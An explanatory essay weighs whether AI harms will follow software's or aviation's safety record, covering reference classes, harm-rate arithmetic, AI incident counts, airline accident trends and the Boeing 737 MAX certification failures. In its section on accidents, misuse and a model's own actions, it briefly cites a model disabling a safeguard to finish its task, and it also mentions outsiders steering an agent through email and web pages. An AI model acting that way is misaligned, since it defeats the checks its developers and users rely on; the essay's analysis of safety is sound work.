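# Will AI's Safety Record Follow Software's or Aviation's?

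## The two forecasts and what a base rate is

The software base rate and the engineered-systems base rate are two forecasts of how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) will cause as its use grows. The first is based on the history of general-purpose software and predicts that AI harms will grow with deployment. The second is based on aviation and predicts that the harm from each use of AI will fall as engineers study failures and regulators' rules mature. General-purpose AI has been in wide public use only since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so its accident record is short and both forecasts rely on the longer record of an older technology.

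### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. A base rate is the frequency or trend of an outcome in that class. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate reference classes with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a new customer's risk from the accident record of drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age or with the same type of car.

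Psychologists call this taking the outside view. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff's 2023 survey of reference classes for disaster from superhuman AI, supports this approach by citing research that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and adjust it. The survey also shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of class. Among species that met a newly capable rival, as large mammals met humans, an average of 6.69% went extinct. Among threats that people have credibly said could end humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, the average chance of extinction was 0.00539%, more than a thousand times lower. Depending on how one combines the classes, the estimated chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

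Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no class is ever clearly correct and that analysts choose one by intuition. They add that a forecast is accurate to the degree that the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. Applying this test to AI means asking what made accident rates fall in aviation, what kept software insecure, and which of those causes AI shares. Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that base rates stay useful when the present differs from the past, because a forecaster who uses them has to state what is actually new.

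### The case from aviation

Early flight was dangerous, but airline accident rates then fell for decades. On the engineered-systems view, they fell mainly because of recursive practice, which means repeatedly investigating failures in service and correcting the design. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins gives the example of pilots sometimes forgetting to lower the landing gear. Investigators traced landing accidents to this lapse, and manufacturers fitted a warning system. Such a correction keeps working because the physics of landing does not change in response to it. Regulation also matured, and eventually regulators had to approve an aircraft's design before it could carry passengers.

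The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made the most direct forecast that AI will become safe as cars and airplanes did. He wrote in a comment, reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, that this will happen through "a process of iterative refinement". In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that airliners took decades of careful engineering to become very safe and that AI is in the same situation. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error involved had killed thousands of passengers. The developer OpenAI makes a similar argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, saying that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from real use of the current one.

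AI may even learn faster than aviation did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by insurers and researchers, estimates that developing a product, deploying it and learning from its service takes about 45 years for airplanes and about 8 months for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, takes a more conditional view than LeCun. He thinks today's AI industry resembles the early and much less safe years of flight, with companies working on safety separately and mostly reacting to mistakes. His article recommends that they pool safety data as airlines do, but it doesn't predict that they will.

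### The case from software

Software developers change their products constantly, and each change can introduce faults that experience with the previous version would not reveal. Aircraft designs stayed nearly the same for long enough that past experience with them still applied. AI looks closer to software in this respect. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities arrive on a similar timescale, so past losses soon become a poor guide to future ones. The short product cycle that lets AI developers learn quickly also makes their lessons go out of date. The choice between the two forecasts depends in large part on how much of a lesson carries over from one model to the next.

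General-purpose software also has a large attack surface, which is the set of points where an adversary can try to affect it. If an AI agent reads email and web pages, the people who write them can also try to steer it.

Those people adapt, and for this reason some security practitioners reject the comparison with safety engineering altogether. *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*, an article in the newsletter Venture in Security, points out that gravity stays the same, while attackers study each new control and look for a way around it. The article starts from a remark by Dug Song, founder of Duo Security, that a plane crashes the same way once or perhaps twice, whereas companies suffer the same kind of breach over and over. Standardization helped transport, but it can backfire in cybersecurity because a single flaw in a network device exposes all of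 the thousands of companies that rely on it. The article concerns ordinary cybersecurity, but *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) extends the argument to AI, comparing the weaknesses of safety training in AI models to the contests between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. It offers a discouraging precedent in the decades of research on securing programs in C and C++, languages that make memory errors easy. That research had little success, and the best solution was to use other languages or spend enormous effort proving the code correct.

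The last part of the case is that software developers have had weak incentives to make their products secure. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Coming Hackastrophe* on Overcoming Bias, says that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but that most developers were in too much of a rush to market to do so. The courts didn't make them slow down either. A practitioner writing as vtrandy, in *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 1/4)*, recalls telling a trade magazine in 2001 that mounting losses would bring significant product liability litigation against vendors. The prediction was wrong. Vendors supply their software "as is" under their licence terms, and customers have mostly borne the losses.

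Narayanan and Kapoor read this history more hopefully. In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they argue that defenders adapted to the first waves of internet worms with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who report flaws. They concede that the transition was neither smooth nor painless.

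The same two authors also don't use one reference class for all of AI. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expects some future applications to resemble transport and others social media. People can quickly trace a crash to a faulty product, which damages the maker's reputation, while researchers still dispute which harms to attribute to social media feeds. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards. On this view, the forecast depends on the sector, especially on how easily people can trace a harm to its source.

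### Harm rate, exposure and total harm

Some of the disagreement between the two forecasts is only apparent, because they describe different quantities. Exposure, *E*, is the amount of use over which harm can occur, such as flights, miles or AI tasks. The harm rate, *r*, is harm per unit of exposure. Total harm, *H*, is their product:

*H* = *r* × *E*

The engineered-systems base rate is a forecast about *r*, and the software base rate is usually a forecast about *H*. Whether they conflict depends on how *r* changes as *E* grows.

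If *r* is constant, total harm grows exactly as fast as use.

If *r* falls by a fixed share *d* each year while use grows by a share *g*, total harm changes each year by a factor of (1 − *d*)(1 + *g*). Total harm falls only when *d* is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). To hold total harm steady, the harm rate must fall by a little under 5% a year if use grows by 5% a year, and by half if use doubles every year.

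The third path is a learning curve that depends on experience instead of the calendar:

*r* = *a* × *X*^(−*b*)

Here *X* is cumulative exposure (all use to date), *a* is a constant that sets the starting level, and *b* measures how strongly experience lowers the rate. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the rate by 2^(−*b*), so a *b* of about 0.32 means the rate falls by 20% per doubling. When use grows exponentially, yearly exposure and cumulative exposure double together. With this *b*, each doubling then multiplies total harm by 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, a 60% increase even though the technology has become safer per use.

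Under exponential growth, *X* stays proportional to *E*, so *H* is proportional to *E*^(1 − *b*). Total harm therefore falls only if *b* exceeds 1, which means that each doubling of experience cuts the harm rate by more than half. The table shows this for a hypothetical AI service that starts with a million tasks and 100 harmful events a year.

| Tasks a year | Harmful events if the rate is constant | If each doubling cuts the rate by 20% (*b* ≈ 0.32) | If each doubling cuts the rate by 60% (*b* ≈ 1.32) |
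|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 million | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| 4 million | 400 | 256 | 64 |
| 8 million | 800 | 410 | 51 |

The condition on *b* applies only while use grows exponentially. Once yearly use levels off, cumulative exposure still increases, so the rate keeps falling, and total harm per year falls for any *b* above zero. Harm can therefore rise during a technology's boom and fall afterwards even if *b* stays the same. Someone comparing a mature industry with a young one can mistake this difference in growth for a difference in learning.

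Published counts of AI incidents are often easy to mistake for rates. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 recorded incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 under a heading about the acceleration of documented harm. It treats the rise as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety work. The count grew by about 55% each year. If use of AI grew faster than that, the rate of incidents fell, but the paper gives no measure of use.

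Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on the harm rate, exposure and the chance that anyone reports an incident, so more press attention alone can raise the count. They estimated harm and exposure separately for US chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them rose from an estimated 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure, measured as conversations in which users sought support on these subjects, rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and after allowing for uncertainty, the team gave only a 59% weight to the finding that exposure had risen while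 the harm rate fell.

Trout and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader index. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Both sets of figures imply a *b* of about 0.54 if yearly use stands in for cumulative use. That is well below 1, the value at which total harm would stop growing. Both are weak evidence, since each compares only a few years and Trout and colleagues call their own data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also find that the worst single losses are getting larger, so *H* could grow faster when measured in money or lives than when measured in incidents.

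The choice of exposure measure also matters, and for some harms there is hardly any good measure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous vehicles, which is a natural choice. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), it has to estimate use from the number of people who bookmarked the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub.

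### Accidents, misuse and a model's own actions

A single harm rate for AI also combines harms with different causes. An accident is a harm nobody intended, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Misuse is harm a person does deliberately with AI's help, as when a fraudster has a model write convincing messages. Researchers call it misalignment when a model takes a harmful action on its own, against the intentions of its developer and user, such as disabling a safeguard that keeps it from finishing its task.

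US government guidance already puts AI accidents and attacks in different reference classes. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises drawing on fields such as transportation and healthcare for AI safety, and recommends its own cybersecurity framework for AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intent and pairs each with its own rules, such as testing before release for unintended failures, and security standards and incident response for deliberate attacks.

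Accidents fit the aviation pattern best, because a developer who finds the cause can often remove it. Misuse is harder to engineer out of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The request is the same whether the email is for marketing or phishing, and only the attacker knows which it is, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. Misuse is also harder to measure. Attackers do not report their attempts and failed attacks leave little trace, which is why Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Researchers disagree about whether a model that takes harmful actions on its own behaves more like a faulty part or an adversary, and the answer determines which pattern those harms fit.

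A mix of accidents and misuse can make total harm fall at first and then rise. Suppose that 90 of the invented service's first 100 harmful events are accidents, whose rate falls by 60% with each doubling of use, and 10 are misuse, whose rate stays constant. Total harm falls from 100 events to 92 at the first doubling, then rises to 98 at the second and 126 at the third. Misuse accounts for 80 of those 126 events, even though the accident rate has kept falling.

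## Jet airliners: how accident rates fell for fifty years

Aviation is the main example behind the engineered-systems base rate, and its record is long enough to measure. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement (MIT News, *Study*).

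| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 73 |

The decline is about 7% a year, or roughly half each decade. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding to deaths per mile or accidents per flight hour because passengers would want to know their risk of dying on the flight they are about to board. The count includes deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but excludes deaths from Covid-19 caught on aircraft. The researchers separately estimate about 4,760 such deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. That is far more than died in crashes in those years, so the measured risk depends on which harms one counts.

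Airline deaths vary too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. According to MIT News, 12 people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, so Barnett compares whole decades.

Risk also varies widely between countries, which the average doesn't show. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In the first two, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the third, which includes all other countries, it was 36.5 times the risk in the top group, or roughly 1 in 2 million. The third group's risk also fell by about half, but it remains decades behind. Airlines in all three groups buy from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft design alone can't explain safe flight. Regulation, training, airports and fleet age must matter too.

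### The 2025 crashes

In January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet collided with a US Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. On 12 June an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, counted 387 deaths in 2025, up from 296 in 2024, although accidents fell from 95 to 85 and fatal accidents from 10 to 4. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, so the rate was 78 deaths per billion passengers, close to the 2018–2022 figure in the table. The comparison is approximate because ICAO's total includes people on the ground.

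The number of fatal accidents in 2025 depends on which accidents are included. ICAO counts four, considering only scheduled flights by larger airplanes. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts eight under a wider definition that includes charter flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts twelve because it includes any model certified to carry more than 14 passengers, even old piston-engined ones. The manufacturers Airbus and Boeing leave the Air India crash out of their statistics until investigators classify its cause.

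IATA's five-year averages still show improvement, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate fell about 37% in nine years, somewhat slower than halving each decade. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, warns that traffic is growing faster than the systems that manage it, and that the industry can't assume its past reliability will continue.

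### Total deaths fell as well

Total deaths in aviation also fell, which a falling accident rate doesn't guarantee. Cirium, an aviation data company, reports that about 1,000 passengers a year typically died in accidents before 2000. The average was 680 in the following decade, 304 in 2010–2019 and about 137 over the five years to 2024, though the pandemic reduced flying in some of those years. For large Western-built jets, the 2004 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* lists 6,484 deaths on board in 1994–2003. The 2026 edition lists 1,115 in 2016–2025, or 1,356 with the Air India crash added. Yearly departures almost doubled between 2003 and 2025.

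Total deaths fell because the risk per boarding fell faster than the number of boardings grew. If the harm rate falls by 7% a year, total harm falls as long as use grows by less than about 7.5% a year. About 1,000 deaths a year at a risk of 1 in 350,000 implies some 350 million boardings a year in the early 1970s. Growth from there to 5 billion in 2025 averages about 5% a year.

In the incident index that Trout and colleagues compiled, AI's harm rate fell far faster than anything in Barnett's series, but total incidents kept doubling because use grew even faster. Total airline deaths fell because a modest yearly improvement continued for fifty years while traffic grew slowly. For total AI incidents to fall too, the harm rate would have to drop even more steeply or use would have to grow much more slowly.

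### Why testing is not enough

Barnett measures the trend but does not establish its causes, although he suggests that collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of US safety agencies all contributed. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, a researcher at the University of Bristol, explains one part of the trend in more detail, the reliability of the aircraft themselves. He starts with the difficulty regulators have in assessing that reliability before an airliner enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. To demonstrate this by testing, engineers would have to run a system without a fault for over 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once would shorten the time, but not enough to be practical.

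Engineers therefore test the parts and combine the results mathematically. Suppose an aircraft has two parts that can each do the same job, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail is the product of the two, or 1 in 100 million. With enough backups, a few affordable tests seem to support a claim of almost perfect reliability.

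The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that takes a bird into one engine is more likely to take one into the other. An engine can also explode and damage the systems around it.

The tests are uncertain because they imitate real conditions imperfectly. The FAA checks whether an engine can survive a bird strike by having freshly killed birds fired from a cannon into the engine while it runs at full power. Engineers have argued for years about how many birds to use, what kind, and at what speed. Such doubts can invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours, though they hardly matter for a claim of one in a thousand.

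Regulators have mostly predicted the safety of new airliners correctly, although by this reasoning they shouldn't be able to predict it at all. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for more than 20 hours a day, which builds up enough flight hours to check the predictions.

### Service experience, design stability and recursive practice

Downer's answer to the puzzle is that regulators rely on how earlier aircraft performed in service rather than on the tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes in the new aircraft will do no harm, and assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. This is closer to how an insurer assesses drivers than to a calculation from first principles. The approach works because manufacturers practise design stability, changing so little between models that the old record still applies.

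Making aircraft safer also takes recursive practice, because millions of flights reveal rare failures that nobody thought to test for. Investigators often learn very specific lessons from these failures, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. Such a lesson is no use if the next aircraft has no such rivets. Keeping designs stable therefore lets corrections accumulate, and Downer says that manufacturers give up or delay commercially attractive innovations to preserve that stability.

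Downer's example of learning is the De Havilland Comet, an early British jet. Two Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, and by his account the accidents revealed that stress was cracking the fuselage at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not exposed the problem because they didn't reproduce flight closely enough. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The correction has lasted seventy years because later jets are still pressurized metal or composite tubes with windows in them.

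Concorde shows the risk of breaking with earlier designs. The supersonic airliner cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, over twice the speed of any airliner flying today, so its designers had to change almost everything. It had a new wing shape, special heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. It also flew unusually high, which created new pressurization problems. Only 14 entered service. Over 27 years they made about 50,000 flights, by Downer's estimate, and had one fatal crash, on takeoff from Paris in July 2000. He concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

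For comparison, Downer says that the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period, which looks far too high. Boeing's 2004 summary lists 429.9 million departures by all large Western-built jets from 1959 to 2003. The summary's loss counts and loss rates for the older 737 models imply about 100 million flights, and the newer models, which entered service in the late 1990s, had only a few years to add to that total. The same summary implies that Concorde made about 88,000 flights.

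By Boeing's figures, Concorde still looks worse than other jets, with 11.4 aircraft lost per million departures against an average of 1.65. But Concorde's rate rests on a single crash in 88,000 flights. A jet with the average loss rate would have had about a one-in-seven chance of at least one loss in that many flights, so bad luck could explain the difference. Before the crash in July 2000, the same method would have made Concorde look like one of the safest airliners ever built. The engineering evidence against Concorde is more persuasive. It had several engines in a single housing, which the rules forbid in other airliners, and Downer reports that this contributed to the crash.

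Concorde also gives reason for caution about new AI models. A clean record over a short period is very weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and a developer can use an older model's record as evidence that a new one is safe only if the new one behaves enough like it.

### Did airliners really change so little?

Some in the industry would disagree with Downer's description of it. He cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regard the move from aluminium to composites (plastics reinforced with fibres) as radical innovation. The Boeing 787 supports their view. About half of its structure is composite, compared with 12% in Boeing's previous jet, the 777, according to MIT Technology Review. It was the first commercial aircraft with a fuselage tube made as a single piece of composite.

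Downer replies that composites were hardly untried, because manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. He adds that engineers' opinions are the wrong measure of how innovative a change is, and that if they consider this one radical, it only shows how conservative they are. The point about military use is better, because the second argument would let him count almost any complaint about radical change as evidence of caution. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, by contrast, advises researchers to ask how the people involved see an innovation, since one group may think it mature and another immature.

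However, the same paper, by Spinardi and Slayton (2015), supports Downer on the larger pattern. Over the previous fifty years, long-range airliners had changed only incrementally from one basic design, a tube with swept wings built mostly of aluminium. Composite aircraft also have a good service record so far. Boeing's 2026 summary lists one Airbus A350 and no 787s destroyed in accidents, but it omits the Air India 787 crash, which investigators have yet to explain.

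A harder problem for Downer's account is that new technology seems to have made flying much safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations, which entered service from 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988. The latest ten-year average for the third generation is 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, and for the fourth it is 0.04. Each generation brought equipment aimed at a known kind of accident:

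- Third-generation jets had electronic displays, better navigation and systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead. Their rate of crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground was 87% lower than the second generation's.
- Fourth-generation jets had fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer can stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits. Their rate of accidents from loss of control in flight was 91% lower than the third generation's.

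Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airlines that can afford newer aircraft may also train their crews better. But differences between airlines probably don't fully explain such large gaps in the types of accidents the equipment was meant to prevent.

These findings fit design stability better than they first appear to. Manufacturers introduced four generations of jets over nearly four decades, made changes to address failures they already understood, and kept most of the rest of the design. Military aircraft had used fly-by-wire and composites for decades before airliners did.

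Downer's account leaves out the crew. In Boeing's 2004 summary, investigators had identified a primary cause for 136 of the aircraft lost in 1994–2003. They blamed the flight crew for 62% of those losses and the airplane for 14%. Reliable airframes made very safe flying possible, but human error caused many of the remaining deaths. From the 1980s airlines routinely trained crews to communicate and share decisions better, and from the 1990s the industry also paid attention to how whole organizations manage risk. Anyone applying aviation's record to AI should therefore consider that pilots are trained professionals working under strict rules, while most people who use AI have no comparable training or rules.

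### Investigation and near misses

Learning from an accident depends on someone investigating it. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens is responsible for the investigation. It should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The aim is to prevent future accidents, so reports end with safety recommendations. Lawsuits and the certification of new designs are separate processes.

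Many final reports on air accidents never appear, or appear years late. IATA found that countries had completed investigations of only 140 of 268 accidents from 2018 to 2023 (Ryan, 2026, *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*). The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for 58% of airline accidents in 2020–2024, but for only 41% of the fatal ones, from which the industry presumably has most to learn. The foundation's president, Hassan Shahidi, told Reuters that investigators often lack expert staff (Claims Journal, 2026, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*). Some cases are politically sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. China has still not published a final report on a 2022 China Eastern crash that killed 123 passengers.

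Surprisingly, accident rates still kept falling. Regions that finish more investigations also do not always have lower accident rates. Africa has both the lowest completion rate in IATA's data, 19%, and the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States have the highest completion rate, 81%, and averaged 2.26 accidents per million flights over five years, compared with 0.18 in North Asia, which completes 67%. One likely reason is that when a manufacturer corrects a design after one well-investigated crash, airlines everywhere benefit, including those in countries that investigate badly. AI developers could spread corrections in the same way, and faster, if they found the right ones.

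Accidents are now so rare that the industry also needs to learn from near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, which gives them a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

Warnings help only if someone acts on them. The Flight Safety Foundation says the findings on the Washington collision revealed a "failure to convert warning signals into timely mitigations". It urges the industry to stop treating repeated close encounters between aircraft as routine.

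Even a finished investigation doesn't guarantee a correction. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, issued 50 recommendations after the collision. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable in September 2026. The main dispute is over cockpit equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft and warns the crew. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said simulations indicated that it could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board has also recommended such equipment after earlier accidents, and the FAA has not said whether it will require it.

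## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification, liability and the cost of a crash

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Software contributed to both crashes, although a regulator had approved the aircraft and Boeing knew that a fatal design error could cost it billions.

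### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The pilots could have stopped it with two switches that cut power to the moving part of the tail,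 but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss from the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the switches. The captain later reported the warning messages but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn how to deal with the fault.

Boeing was not the only company at fault. A Florida repair firm had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the firm's certificate for poor procedures and records. Indonesian investigators also found that photographs said to document the sensor's installation showed a different airplane. Even so, Boeing should not have designed an airliner that one bad sensor could bring down.

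### How the MAX passed type certification

Under type certification, a manufacturer must show a regulator that a design meets safety rules before the aircraft may carry passengers. The regulator can amend the certificate to cover a new version of an approved aircraft, concentrating its review on what has changed. The FAA approved the first 737 in 1967 and the MAX, its twelfth derivative, in March 2017.

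Relying on design stability in this way rewards a manufacturer for making changes look small. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

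Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots moving from the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The FAA also delegated part of the checking to Boeing. Certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, act for the FAA in judging whether systems comply with its rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure. According to the House committee, several of them knew about problems with MCAS that the FAA did not:

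- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misbehave. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
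- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS with more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about this change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version.

Boeing also failed to submit certification documents describing the stronger version, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Yet the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in an audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so complying with the rules did not ensure that the aircraft was safe. The inspector general blamed weaknesses in the process itself, including poor guidance on adding new technology to old models and delegated staff who were not independent enough.

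### Why approving software is difficult

Backups help only if they fail independently, and identical copies of a program do not. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle, and the identical backup shut down for the same reason.

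Regulators therefore look closely at how developers write airborne software. The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels of required effort, based on how serious a failure would be. At the strictest levels, developers must trace the code to written requirements and have other people check much of the work. The manufacturer's safety assessment determines the level. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, because it assumed pilots would quickly correct any malfunction.

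The standard is also much better at finding code that departs from its requirements than at finding bad requirements. MCAS had bad requirements, since its designers had specified that it should act on one sensor. AI presents a more basic difficulty because developers train a large model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot trace each behaviour to a requirement.

### Why the second crash followed the first

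The FAA knew within days of the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. It issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the tail moves by itself, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks.

In December FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, a future fleet of 4,800 MAXs would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the directive in force. They expected a fix by July 2019. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, this would be about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred MAXs were flying, so the estimate implied roughly a 1% chance of another crash between October and March.

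The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, but the evidence for this was already poor. MCAS had misfired on two known flights. One crashed, and the other recovered with help from an extra pilot. The FAA also did not have the result of Boeing's simulator test. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with a fault that both organizations knew about, bringing the fleet to 387.

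In February 2019, less than a month before the Ethiopian crash, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Investigators had found a cause quickly, as recursive practice requires, but the correction came too late to prevent the second crash.

### Grounding, redesign and reform

A regulator can ground a fleet, forbidding every aircraft of a model to fly. Grounding immediately stops further harm, before anyone fully understands the fault. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

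The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes a new software design that used two flight-control computers at once, followed by failure tests, audits of the software's development and trials with airline crews. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new training, which included the simulator sessions Boeing had tried to avoid. The FAA also took over inspecting each newly built MAX.

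Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that, during this review, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Congress reformed certification in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf, and penalizes supervisors who interfere with those employees. The inspector general's office recommended updating the rule on changed aircraft, which let the MAX build on its predecessors' approval, and still lists that recommendation as unfinished.

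The reforms did not prevent another serious lapse. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because crucial bolts were missing, though nobody died. Downer distinguishes avoidable lapses like this one from failures that reveal something engineers could not have known, and he considers the two MAX crashes avoidable too. Avoidable failures raise a question about incentives, because people at the company already knew enough to prevent them.

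### Who paid

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs what airlines owe for deaths on most international flights. An airline must compensate a passenger's family for proven losses up to about $200,000, whether or not it was at fault. Above that amount, it can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer, which families can also sue directly under national law.

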